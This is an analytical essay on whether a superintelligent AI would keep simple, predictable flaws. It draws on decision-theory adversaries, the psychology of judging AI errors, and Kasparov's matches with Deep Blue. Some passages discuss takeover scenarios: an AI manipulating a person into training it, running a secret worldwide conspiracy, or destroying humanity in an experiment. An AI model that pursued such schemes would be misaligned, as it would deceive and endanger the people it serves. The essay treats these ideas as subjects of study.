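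Several people in the discussion of *The first AGI will be a buggy mess* thought that a general learner would look for its own gaps. One of them said that people with enough education find the books they need for a new subject without a teacher. Titotal answered that some skills don't come from books, and that an AI with a robot body and every manual ever written on backflips still wouldn't land one on its first attempt. A critic replied that the AI would know this and would either avoid plans that required a backflip or find a way to practise first, perhaps by manipulating a person into training it.

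Titotal doubted that an AI could avoid such steps in a large plan, because there is no training set for running a secret worldwide conspiracy and people's reactions are hard to predict. Another participant thought a patient AI could wait until it had improved enough to take those steps safely. But the AI might not have time to wait if it expected a rival AI to appear, a pressure titotal has modelled elsewhere.

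The critics also pointed out that Go programs went from beating good players to clearly surpassing the best in months. Titotal replied that a Go program can play against itself at machine speed. Developers of self-driving cars had to collect examples of rare events from real roads, which took far longer than people had expected. On this view, an AI will close its gaps quickly where it can practise at machine speed and slowly where each attempt takes time in the outside world.

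An AI that tries a backflip and falls has still chosen well if it estimated its chance of landing at 20 per cent and the attempt was its best option. A person who predicted the fall knew nothing that the AI didn't. The AI makes a predictable error only if it expects to land when the observer knows that it probably won't. The critics' reply therefore depends on how well the AI judges its own abilities, which is another skill that its training may have neglected. An AI can be well calibrated across thousands of tests in familiar areas and still be overconfident in areas where it has never tested itself.

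### Practice, failure and harder problems

Another argument for persistent errors applies even to an agent that understands its own limits perfectly. Its premise is that knowing how to do things matters more than knowing facts, because intelligence matters for what it enables an agent to do. Agents learn how to do things by trying, failing and adjusting. Books spare readers some of those failures, but largely because they record other people's attempts. An agent that attempts something radically new has no such record, so it has to make some of the mistakes itself. However much it learns, there will always be harder problems it hasn't yet mastered, and if it keeps attempting them, it will keep making mistakes.

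The claim that practice needs failure is the easiest step to dispute. Existing records may contain much practical knowledge that nobody has extracted yet. An agent could also fail in a simulation instead of in the world. One defender of this idea expects mistakes almost to disappear at extreme levels of intelligence, because an agent can learn a lot from little data by running simulations. To simulate a gas of a million molecules that all follow the same rules, for example, it needs only enough measurements to learn those rules. This works only if the agent has the rules right and has enough computing power. Chaotic systems would still limit its forecasts, and it could not safely simulate a mind smarter than itself, because running the simulation would amount to creating that mind.

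The last step also depends on the agent's goals. An agent with modest goals can keep to tasks it has already mastered. Even a dangerous plan might not require a superintelligence to work at the limit of its abilities, if the plan involved only problems that humans could solve with a thousand years to think and many attempts.

The argument is most convincing for an agent that takes on harder problems as it improves. If it always works on problems that it can solve 70 per cent of the time, it will continue to fail at 30 per cent of them at every level of ability. An observer can predict that rate, but so can the agent, and the observer can't say which attempts will fail or what the agent should do instead.

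A weaker observer may also be unable to see mistakes of this kind. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, and expert reviewers found a serious gap in it, which he repaired the following year with a colleague's help. Most people could not have found the gap even with a year to look. One critic of the practice argument pointed out that mistakes at that level also did nothing to reduce humanity's advantage over chimpanzees.

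A defender of the argument largely agreed, and did not expect people to recognise a superintelligence's errors. The defender thought these errors made it more dangerous, because an AI that could already defeat humanity on purpose might also destroy it by accident, in an experiment with physics that nobody else understood. This version of the case is compatible with efficiency relative to humans, because it predicts that errors will persist but not that they will be obvious to us.

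*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers a way to measure part of this difference. It divides a model's error into bias, a consistent tendency to be wrong in the same way, and variance, which comes from inconsistency:

*error = bias² + variance*.

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its average squared error is 4. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 half the time has no bias and a variance of 4, which gives the same error. Both models are always wrong, but you can predict the direction of the mistake only for the first. In a synthetic test, variance came to dominate the error as models grew larger. If the same holds for more capable systems in the real world, their remaining mistakes will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, and they will be harder for people to predict.

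An agent can reduce the variance in its answers by answering a question several times and averaging the results. It can't average an action it can take only once, though it can compare several plans before acting.

### A flaw in how the agent chooses

An agent could also know all the relevant facts and have plenty of practice, but follow a principle of choice that fails in unusual situations. In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper (2020) argues that even an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could have stable delusions of this kind. He acknowledges the case for efficiency, that a superintelligence ought to see that a choice is bad if a human can, but he thinks there could be exceptions.

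Casper calls a weakness an Achilles heel if it has four properties. Developers can introduce it through design or training, it stays in the system over time, it causes failures in niche situations, and it does little or no harm in ordinary ones. The last property explains why normal testing might miss it. Casper hypothesizes that a highly successful agent can have such a flaw, not that every one will. He says evidence that developers could rarely or never build advanced systems with these flaws would refute the hypothesis.

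One of his examples is a game with two boxes. Before each round, a predictor that has the agent's source code works out which box the agent will choose. It puts a loss of $1 in that box and $3 in the other. The agent follows causal decision theory, which tells it to choose whatever will cause the best expected result. Its choice can't change what is already in the boxes, so it treats the contents as fixed. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the loss being in box A. Then the two boxes appear to be worth

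*A: −1 × p + 3 × (1 − p) = 3 − 4p*,

*B: 3 × p − 1 × (1 − p) = 4p − 1*.

The two values always add up to $2, so at least one box always looks worth $1 or more. The agent plays, takes the box that looks better, and loses $1, because the predictor foresaw this reasoning. After a hundred rounds it has lost $100, even though a child watching the game could tell it to stop.

The agent can be good at arithmetic and well informed and still lose, because it treats its choice as independent of a prediction that came from a copy of its own reasoning. People rarely face a predictor that reliable, but anyone who has a copy of an AI's software may be able to run it to see what it will do. The example does require the predictor to foresee everything. An agent that picked its box by tossing a coin the predictor couldn't predict would win $1 per round on average.

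Casper also describes how such a flaw might arise if developers train an agent to compare what it won with what it would have won by choosing differently in the same situation. In a game like this one, the other box would always have been better, so the training will push the agent towards causal reasoning. In ordinary tasks, the same method might work very well and give the developers no reason to change it.

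Self-knowledge can remove some of these flaws. Casper imagines a gene that causes both a painful disorder and a love of bananas. Evidential decision theory recommends whatever choice would be the best news about your situation. It seems to recommend refusing a banana, because people who eat them are more likely to have the gene, even though refusing can't change your genes. But if you notice that you crave one, you already have the bad news. Eating the banana is no further evidence of the gene, so you may as well enjoy it. This defence works for an agent that can observe its own inclinations, but Casper points out that it fails if a perfectly reliable predictor has told the agent that either it has the gene and will eat, or it lacks the gene and won't.

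The agent in the box game can also avoid its weakness. If it learns about the game before the predictor studies it, causal decision theory itself recommends that it rewrite its code to stop following causal decision theory, because doing so will change what the predictor expects. Casper accepts that a system might fix some Achilles heels just by knowing about them, perhaps after reading his paper. It might also build a successor without the flaw. For this reason, he says most of the weaknesses he describes are not stable by default in systems that create new agents.

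People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. Casper judges a principle by whether an agent would want to commit to it in advance, and he acknowledges that others use different standards. Philosophers who fully understand some of his other puzzles still disagree about what the agent should do, so neither answer is an obvious move. The box game supports his case better because hardly anyone would advise the agent to keep playing.

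If a superintelligence kept a flaw like this, it would not be instrumentally efficient in that situation, even relative to a child. Casper has shown that an agent could reason well almost everywhere and still have such a flaw. Defenders of efficiency doubt that the flaw would survive in an agent able to study and redesign itself, and Casper has not shown that it would. The flaw also would not necessarily give people much control, because a powerful agent might refuse to follow the rules of the game and take the money from both boxes.

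## Why people expect a smarter agent to have a simple flaw

People who expect a superintelligence to have a simple flaw tend to get the idea from films about rebellious machines, clever people they have known who had obvious shortcomings, or chatbots they have seen make silly mistakes, rather than from decision theory. Some of these experiences are evidence about AI, while others only explain why the expectation feels natural. An expectation can be correct even if it came from a poor source, but that source gives other people no reason to share it.

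### Stories that need a beatable enemy

An audience wants the heroes to have a chance, so if the enemy is stronger and cleverer than they are, the writer has to give it a weakness simple enough to follow. If Ultron had released a virus instead of lifting a city into the sky, the Avengers would have had no robots to fight. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "idiot plots" for stories that depend on a character doing something stupid because it suits the writer.

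In "Charlie X", a 1966 episode of *Star Trek*, the logical Mr Spock loses a game of three-dimensional chess to Captain Kirk and criticises Kirk's inspired play as "illogical", although a winning move is a logical choice for any player who wants to win. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another page on the site, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the scene. Spock isn't a machine, but he loses in the way people expect a machine to lose. That expectation is an example of mechanomorphism, the assumption that an AI will be rigid, literal and uncreative. The same assumption misled the chess champion Garry Kasparov about computers.

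In *Won't machines be fundamentally uncreative, or otherwise fatally flawed?*, Yudkowsky and Soares show how such stories might look from the other side by imagining that the dodos of Mauritius made films. In a dodo film about the arrival of humans, the invaders have guns and steel, but their intelligence also gives them existential angst. They freeze in despair at the last minute, and the heroic dodos peck them to death. In reality, the humans' advantages came with no such weakness. True stories can mislead in a similar way. An army with machine guns usually beats one without them, but people love to recount the exceptions.

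Yudkowsky calls the underlying mistake generalization from fictional evidence, which means drawing conclusions about the real world from events invented for a story. His 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* argues that people treat the *Terminator* films as a historical case even though they don't believe them. Nobody who had watched the films hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, but when he mentions very smart AI, people bring up the nuclear war it led to in *The Terminator*, much as they might bring up a war in fourteenth-century Italy.

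A storyteller also has to specify details that nobody can know in advance, and each one makes the whole story less likely to come true. If a plot depends on 20 independent details, each with a 50% chance of happening, the chance that all of them happen is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Asking whether the future will be like a particular film singles out one of those million possibilities without any evidence that it deserves the attention.

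This objection is stronger against particular flaws than against flaws in general. The idea that a paradox will paralyse an AI is a detail from a script, while the idea that an AI will have some weakness is much less specific and so more likely from the start. Yudkowsky also doesn't measure how much films influence people. He reports only that more than half the time, a film or novel is the first thing people mention when he brings up advanced AI. Films make a beatable AI easy to picture, but they give no reason to expect one. The dodo film is also fiction. It shows how the losing side might imagine a flaw in the winners, but only the real fate of the dodos is evidence that the winners needn't have one.

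### Paying for strengths with weaknesses

Audiences may also accept the villain's weakness because it seems fair. People often assume that something very good in one respect must be worse in another, which psychologists call compensatory reasoning.

Chernev (2007), in *Jack of All Trades or Master of One?*, tested this with 227 students, who rated products such as toothpastes on a nine-point scale. One toothpaste prevented cavities, another whitened teeth, and a third did both. Nothing in the descriptions suggested that the third was worse at either job. Yet across all the products, students who had not first thought about prices rated the specialist 7.59 on average for its speciality and the all-in-one product 6.21 for the same quality. When that specialist was missing from the set, the all-in-one product scored 7.24, about a point higher.

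In a shop, this is often a sensible way to think. If two toothpastes cost the same and one is better at everything, the maker of the other will have to improve it or cut its price, so a shopper can reasonably suspect that the better one has a hidden drawback. The students seem to have reasoned this way. Those who expected the all-in-one product to be the most expensive rated it 7.18, perhaps because they saw the price as its drawback.

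Accurate experience can also lead people to expect trade-offs where none exist. Suppose you roll two dice many times but write down only the rolls that total 9 or more. The dice don't affect each other, but on your list a 3 on one die always comes with a 6 on the other, while a 6 comes with an average of only 4.5. Similarly, if an employer hires people whose combined skill and charm meet some standard, her most skilful employees will tend to be less charming than the rest, even if the two qualities are unrelated in the wider population. Anyone who learned about people only in that office would conclude that skilful people are generally less charming.

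A superintelligence would not have to cost the same as a human or have the same total ability. Developers have limited computing power and may have to sacrifice one ability to improve another. This makes the system weaker at some tasks than it could have been, but not necessarily weaker than a human.

Compensatory reasoning about people is also narrower than the shopping experiments suggest. *Compensation between warmth and competence* (Kervyn de Meerendré, Yzerbyt and Judd, 2010) reviews experiments in which participants compared two people or groups. If one seemed more competent, participants tended to judge the other warmer. The effect appeared only between warmth and competence. If people judge AI the same way, they may infer that a brilliant system is cold, but this gives them no reason to expect it to overlook an easy chess move.

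Many people believe that gifted people have weaknesses that balance their strengths. In *The Mad Genius Stereotype*, Baudson (2016) analysed a survey of 1,029 German adults, funded by the high-IQ society Mensa. The respondents fell into two groups with similar views of gifted people's potential and achievements, but one group, twice as large as the other, also expected them to have emotional and social problems. Yet according to the research that Baudson reviews, gifted people are no more prone to depression or anxiety than others, and they are just as agreeable. Respondents who knew a gifted person were not significantly less likely to expect these problems. Since a belief in balancing weaknesses can be common without being accurate, its popularity is poor evidence that an AI will have them.

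### Judging an AI by what people find hard

If people applied this idea of balance to AI, they would expect a capable system to have trouble with some easy tasks. Researchers found nearly the opposite when they asked people to predict the answers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) took 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests. They measured the difficulty of each question by the share of adults who got it wrong, then gave all the questions to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT. It answered 82 per cent correctly, compared with 67 per cent for the adults. But it failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, including the easiest.

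The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's answers gave it about a 90 per cent chance of answering the easiest questions correctly and 65 per cent for the hardest. They overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection, meaning that people assume whatever is difficult for humans is also difficult for an AI.

Projection also affects what people infer from a mistake. Suppose a teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. Strong pupils get a certain easy question wrong 1 per cent of the time and weak pupils 20 per cent, so a wrong answer makes the odds 20 to 1 that the pupil is weak. On a hard question that strong pupils miss 50 per cent of the time and weak pupils 90 per cent, a wrong answer makes the odds only 1.8 to 1. The teacher is right to worry more about a mistake on the easy question.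 But ChatGPT's failures had little to do with how hard people found the questions, so a mistake on an easy question was no more revealing than one on a hard question. Participants still lost more confidence in it when they saw it fail an easy question.

The same thing happened with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. Most of its answers are very useful, but Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents some of its real mistakes. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where in the car to install the seat is as useless as one about brands of baby food, but a person might more easily misunderstand the question in the first way. Parents had rated both kinds of answer as equally useless. Even so, participants who saw the stranger kind lowered their opinion of the chatbot's performance by 80 per cent more than those who saw the more human kind.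 When then offered a link to the chatbot or a link to parenting articles, 39 per cent of them chose the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of the others.

Experience corrected these expectations only partly. In another experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a mathematics question to a human or an AI, and saw the result each time. The humans correctly answered 78 per cent of the easy questions and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI correctly answered 66 per cent of both. Participants then had to assign ten questions of each kind. Giving them all to the AI would produce 13.2 correct answers on average, but giving the easy ones to humans would raise that to 14.4. When the AI had a name, Morgan, and other human touches, 34 per cent of participants gave it every question, compared with 15 per cent when it was presented as a black box. People apparently found it easier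 to accept that the AI was worse than humans at easy questions when it seemed less like a person.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied similar inferences across 79 kinds of task. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements and trained a program to predict when people would revise their estimates. On average, it predicted a 46 per cent chance of a revision after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. For example, it predicted that people who saw a model answer a basic question about colour correctly would probably not revise their expectations about a complex chemistry question, but that they would be more likely to if the model got the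 colour question wrong.

Vafa and colleagues then used the program to simulate people deciding which questions to trust a model with. When these simulated users required only a 50 per cent chance of a correct answer, GPT-4 ranked first of eight models. When they required 99 per cent, it ranked last, although the scores were close, at 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best model. The researchers think success on some questions made people overconfident about others. One of the other models, for instance, answered an economics question correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic.

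Projection therefore doesn't explain why anyone would expect a brilliant AI to have a simple flaw before seeing one, since the participants mostly made the opposite mistake. But it does help explain why a silly error makes such a strong impression, and why some people conclude from it that the AI isn't intelligent at all. Projection may even be accurate on some tasks. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found this similarity in reasoning about content moderation dilemmas, which involve deciding which posts a website should allow.

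### Losing trust after a mistake

People may also be harsher on a machine than on a person who makes the same mistake. If you leave your usual route to avoid traffic and arrive 20 minutes late, you will probably shrug it off, but if your satellite navigation made that choice, you may hesitate to trust it again. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) use this example in *Algorithm Aversion* to introduce five studies of how people react when an algorithm errs.

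In one of these studies, participants acted as a business school's admissions officer and predicted how well past applicants had done. Some first made 15 forecasts and saw how accurate they were, others saw 15 forecasts from a statistical model, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. The bonus was a dollar for each forecast, out of ten, that was close enough to the truth.

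The model outperformed the human forecasters in all five studies, which had between 206 and 1,036 participants each. But people who had seen the model's forecasts, and therefore its errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

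One explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect. According to *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (2025), they therefore treat any error as evidence that the whole system is inadequate, while they blame a person's error on the circumstances. Bonezzi (2022) suggests that people also overestimate how well they understand human decisions, because they project their own thinking onto other humans more than onto algorithms. A person's mistake may then seem easier to understand and forgive, even if their reasoning was as hidden as the algorithm's.

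People can have good reasons to worry more about a machine's error than a person's. A tired clerk who adds up a column wrongly will probably get it right tomorrow, but a program with a faulty rule will make the same mistake whenever the same case comes up. If you have seen only one error from each, you may be able to predict more from the program's. But participants in the admissions study who had seen both sets of forecasts could compare 15 forecasts from each forecaster, not just one error, and their bonus depended only on which forecaster came close more often.

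Later research has not found a general dislike of algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. They also noted that others had cited the 2015 paper as if it were about how often people use algorithms, when it was about the effect of seeing one err. *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence* (2021) asked participants to choose between investment funds managed by people or by algorithms, and found that about as many were averse to algorithms as favoured them. Participants who expected less of the algorithms gave more weight to their apparent errors. This supports part of the original explanation, but only for some people.

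*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (2023) notes that researchers also disagree about what counts as aversion. Some use the term only when people reject an algorithm they can recognise as the best option, while others apply it to any disapproval of algorithms. Some of the conflicting results may therefore come from measuring different things. Under either definition, someone who distrusts an algorithm after watching it fail has seen a real error, and the bias is in how much they conclude from it.

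### Learning from real failures

Many people expect simple errors from AI because they have seen AI make them. ChatGPT passed a business school exam in operations management but failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry", as Dreyfuss and Raux mention. Expecting the next AI system to fail in this way after watching several others do so is ordinary induction. Unlike the films or the sense of fairness, these past failures are a real reason to believe in the flaw.

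A rule devised by the mathematician Laplace gives a rough idea of how strong the reason is. If all *n* cases so far have had some property and you know nothing else about the next one, the chance that it will have it too is *(n + 1)/(n + 2)*. If ten AI systems have all made simple errors, the chance that the eleventh will make them is 11/12, or about 92 per cent. But the rule assumes that the eleventh system is the same sort of thing as the other ten. That is a fair assumption about next year's chatbot if developers build it by similar methods. It is much less safe for a superintelligence, because its greater ability might remove the errors.

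*If Anyone Builds It* observes that nobody on Earth has a worldwide reputation for never doing stupid things in general. You have probably seen every clever person you know do something foolish, and you were probably right to think most of it foolish. But these people were only somewhat more capable than you overall, and none was as far ahead of you at everything as Magnus Carlsen is at chess, so your experience with them is limited evidence about a much smarter AI.

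The failures people hear about are also a biased sample. Suppose a chatbot answers a million easy questions a day and gets one in ten thousand wrong. It will make a hundred silly mistakes daily, and users will share the funniest. Anyone who sees these learns that such mistakes happen, but not how rare they are.

Past failures are also better evidence that a system will fail at some easy task than evidence of which task it will be. Developers hear about famous failures and can train the next version to avoid them. For example, asking a superintelligence to count the letters in "strawberry" would probably not defeat it, because its developers would probably have known about that mistake for years.

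## Whether the imagined flaw comes from the person imagining it

To name an easy task that a future AI will fail, a person has to picture how it would think, and most people do this by imagining themselves in its place. According to Yudkowsky and Soares on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, we have little choice, because we can't simulate another brain neuron by neuron. Instead, we use our own brain to act out the other's situation and see what it does. This works best between similar minds. On the covers of old pulp magazines, for example, bug-eyed aliens carried off beautiful women. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the artists put themselves in the alien's place and found the woman attractive, without considering whether a giant insect would.

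### The projection argument

The same habit may produce the simple flaws that people expect in a superintelligence. Call the person who is trying to predict what another agent will do the modeller. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A modeller predicts another mind by running their own mind in its place.
2. The simulation can contain only moves that the modeller is able to find.
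3. If the simulated agent finds no good move, the real agent may still find one, because perhaps only the modeller missed it.
4. If the modeller assumes at the start that the agent has a flaw, the simulated agent will show that flaw whether or not the real one has it.
5. So a failure that occurs only in the simulation is no evidence that the real agent would fail.

A homeowner who wonders whether a burglar could get in might check every door and window, find them all locked, and decide the house is safe. The burglar then gets the spare key from a neighbour. The imagined burglar was stuck only because the homeowner couldn't think of another way in.

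Alternatively, the homeowner might think of the spare key but feel sure that burglars are too stupid to ask for it. Predictions that an AI will miss an obvious move are like this. The observer has already found the move, so they must have some reason to think the AI won't. The homeowner has some evidence if burglars in that town have never asked a neighbour for a key, but a prediction based only on a low opinion of burglars just restates that opinion.

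The argument applies only to predictions that people make by simulation. An insurer who expects burglars to enter 2 per cent of a city's houses next year may have based that figure on counts of past burglaries, without imagining what any burglar thinks.

### Characters smarter than their authors

The novelist Vernor Vinge ran into this limit early in his career, when he tried to write about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of editor John Campbell's rejection letter, which began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

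An author can't give a character an idea that the author is unable to think of, but can make the character seem quicker than the author. A detective can solve in a second a case that took the author a month to construct, and the author can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the point to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that played Kasparov. If you always knew exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well as it did by making the same moves. So if you play worse than Deep Blue, you can't predict all its moves. A commenter objected that you could work through its program with pencil and paper. That's possible in theory but would take far too long, and the principle concerns what people can predict without a machine's help. It also doesn't apply to games as simple as tic-tac-toe, which you can play perfectly.

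Vinge's principle rules out predicting all of a smarter agent's moves, but some can still be predicted. An amateur can often predict that a grandmaster who has just lost a queen will take the opponent's queen in return. An amateur might also know that a certain program always mishandles one rare ending, and still lose to it every time because their games never get that far. A smarter agent could therefore still make predictable errors, but the principle does show why imagining the agent's thoughts is a poor way to find them.

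You can sometimes predict the outcome of a smarter agent's actions without predicting the actions. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will reach the airport, because your friend wants to get you there and knows the way. One commenter saw nothing strange in this, since you can also predict the temperature of a room with the thermostat set to 20°C without knowing when the heating will come on.

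An imaginary program called RandomBlue makes the difference clearer. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you should expect very different results. If you always give a total of 5 per cent to moves that look terrible to you, RandomBlue has about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of making at least one of them over 40 moves. If Deep Blue makes such a move, it has probably found that the move is better than it looks.

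That conclusion requires separate evidence that Deep Blue is strong. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that an agent could surprise us by considering options that people find hard to think about, yet still be less competent than people overall. Predictions about who will win can also be wrong. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, by the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat, reports that most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six in his 1997 match against the computer, but he scored two and a half.

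### Kasparov and Deep Blue

In 1989, an interviewer for a French magazine pointed out that two top grandmasters had already lost to computers and asked Kasparov whether a computer would one day be world champion. Winter's *Kasparov Interviews* reproduces his answer: "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" Kasparov added that no program would ever surpass human intelligence, including intuition and imagination, and asked whether the interviewer could picture a machine writing a novel. He had some evidence for his view, since he easily won a two-game match that year against Deep Thought, an earlier version of Deep Blue.

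On 10 February 1996, Kasparov lost the first game of a six-game match against Deep Blue. During the game, Deep Blue pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily take it. Kasparov called this "a wonderful and extremely human move" in his essay for *Time* magazine, *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*. The move broke up his pawns and opened the board while his king was somewhat exposed. He had thought that no computer would play it, because computers evaluated positions mainly by counting material and couldn't assess the long-term effects of changing the pawn structure.

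Kasparov later learned that Deep Blue had calculated six moves ahead, to the point where it won the pawn back, so by its calculation the move wasn't a sacrifice. This reassured him, and for the rest of the match he exploited the usual weaknesses of computers. He once slightly changed the order of moves in a well-known opening. A human would have seen that the change was meaningless, but Deep Blue couldn't usefully compare the position with those in its database and failed to find a good plan. He also avoided giving it anything definite to calculate towards, such as winning material or attacking his king. He won three of the remaining five games and drew the other two.

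IBM's team then spent a year improving the machine. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, it became twice as fast, examining about 200 million positions a second. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked full-time on testing it and adding to its chess knowledge, and the team worked hard on the kinds of positions that computers usually play badly. Kasparov prepared to play a typical computer. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, he describes following the conventional wisdom, which was to play slowly, avoid early confrontations and wait for the machine to make positional mistakes. This worked perfectly in the first game of the 1997 match but not in any of the later games.

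During that first game, Deep Blue made a strange move that Kasparov took for deep strategy. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* reports one designer's explanation that a glitch had prevented the program from selecting any of the moves it had analysed, so it made a random one. Kasparov's interpretation would usually be the right one for a surprising move by a strong player. Boyd, of the University of Houston, recounts the author Nate Silver's view that the move badly shook Kasparov's confidence. This may be exaggerated, since Schaeffer and Plaat describe him as exuberant after the game.

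In the second game, Deep Blue could have won material, but this would have given Kasparov good play in return. It took about 15 minutes over the move instead of its usual three, then chose a quiet bishop move that kept its advantage without giving him those chances. Kasparov eventually resigned, trusting that the machine would not have allowed him a draw. People analysing the game online soon found that he could have drawn by perpetual check, attacking the king again and again so that it could never escape.

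After the third game, Kasparov suggested that humans might have been choosing Deep Blue's moves. He couldn't understand how a computer could find the brilliant bishop move and then miss an "easy" draw. Schaeffer and Plaat explain that the program could search far enough ahead to find the benefits of the bishop move, but not quite far enough to find the draw. They also point out that the draw may not have been so easy, since Kasparov had missed it too. Deep Blue had made a real mistake, but Kasparov didn't see it in time, even though he had every reason to look for one.

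The third, fourth and fifth games were draws. In the sixth, Kasparov made a well-known opening blunder on his seventh move, probably by playing two moves in the wrong order, and lost the match 3½ to 2½. He remained world champion because the match was not for the title, as Chabris notes in *Brave New Chess World*.

### A human minus the creative parts

Yudkowsky and Soares blame Kasparov's 1989 prediction on mechanomorphism, the expectation that an AI will behave like a stereotypical machine. They speculate that people make this mistake because the human brain sharply separates animals from other things. Some patients with brain damage can recognise objects by sight but not animals, while others have the opposite problem. This is good evidence that the brain handles animals and objects differently, but it doesn't show that this difference misled Kasparov.

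On their account, he pictured a chess computer as a human player without creativity, who would find the moves that seem logical and miss the ones that seem inspired. But whether a move seems inspired depends on the person looking at it, and Deep Blue could find a winning queen sacrifice by searching through enough possibilities. A human player who lost all passion for chess would probably play much worse, but Deep Blue never had any passion and did not need it, just as a robotic arm does not need blood.

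Yudkowsky and Soares think that mechanomorphism comes from the same mistake as anthropomorphism, the habit of treating something as if it were human. Although the two look like opposites, in both cases people assume that any mind that works must work like a human one. Somebody who expects a machine to play defective chess because it lacks human creativity is still using a human player as the model. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same criticism of the argument that an AI would blindly carry on with its task until it killed everyone, never knowing that people wanted something else, even though that argument supports their own conclusion.

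Mechanomorphism explains Kasparov's 1989 interview better than it explains his surprise in 1996, because by 1996 he was reasoning from how chess programs worked. They judged positions largely by material and could look only a limited number of moves ahead, but he underestimated how much a very fast search could achieve. He was also partly right about intuition. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Stockfish now uses a neural network to evaluate positions at a glance and would play worse without it.

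### A bad reason for a correct prediction

A person who expects a flaw only because of a stereotype may still be right. Suppose you think there is a 30 per cent chance that a certain chess program plays badly when pawns block the centre of the board. If you would imagine this weakness whether or not the program had it, imagining it is no evidence either way. Showing that the idea came from a stereotype therefore removes a bad reason for believing in the flaw, but doesn't lower the chance below 30 per cent.

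Now suppose a strong player studies the program's games and reports the weakness. If such players report it 80 per cent of the time when it exists and 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't, the report multiplies the odds that the weakness exists by eight, from 3:7 to 24:7, or a chance of about 77 per cent.

Kasparov did something similar in 1996. After losing a game to Deep Blue, he studied its play, found real weaknesses and used them to win the match. His description of its intelligence as "inefficient" and "inflexible" fits the stereotype of a machine, but he had several games to support it, and a stereotype can be accurate about a particular machine.

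It may not stay accurate, however. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, says in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* that Kasparov couldn't use the same tricks in 1997. The improved machine still had weaknesses. Schaeffer and Plaat describe aimless play in the fourth game and a strange offer to trade queens in the fifth, both of which gave Kasparov an advantage. He won neither game, though they believe he played the better chess over the whole match.

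### The ideal reasoner as a projection

People can also project when they expect an AI to have no blind spots. When Kasparov trusted Deep Blue not to miss the draw, he was relying on his idea of a machine that never miscalculates. As a result, he lost half a point, which would have tied the match if the other results had stayed the same.

Drexler makes a similar criticism of research on superintelligence. He observes that researchers usually imagine the AI as a rational agent pursuing goals, an idea first developed as an idealised model of human decision makers. In an online comment, he wrote more bluntly that "rational agent models are anthropomorphic". Such a model is a person choosing between options, with the tiredness, forgetfulness and bias removed. It may fit a real AI no better than the idea of a human without creativity fit Deep Blue.

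Drexler's essay *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026) argues that people expect a powerful AI to behave like a creature, with its own goals and a drive to preserve itself, because every intelligence they have known came from evolution. AI developers select systems for how well they perform tasks, and a single product may combine dozens of models that run only when needed. If Drexler is right, this weakens the argument that a superintelligence would hunt down its own flaws. A collection of models with no lasting goals might never look for them, so its developers would have to, and they might concentrate on the flaws that bother their customers. Drexler accepts that people could build an AI that pursues lasting goals, and the argument would still apply to such a system.

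In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, writes that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests that "pure rationality" can be separated from the emotions and cultural biases that shape human thought. If human intelligence is as closely integrated as she suggests, removing those biases from a person might not leave a better reasoner. But her evidence comes from humans, and assuming that an AI must have the same structure would itself be anthropomorphic. Deep Blue played chess at Kasparov's level without any emotions, but chess is much narrower than general intelligence, so this doesn't show that a general intelligence could do without them.

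*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) summarises a talk in which Mitchell called it a fallacy to assume that what is easy for us is objectively easy. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants apparently made this assumption when they predicted ChatGPT's answers. The ideal reasoner may therefore seem to have no simple flaws partly because the modeller judged simplicity by human standards.

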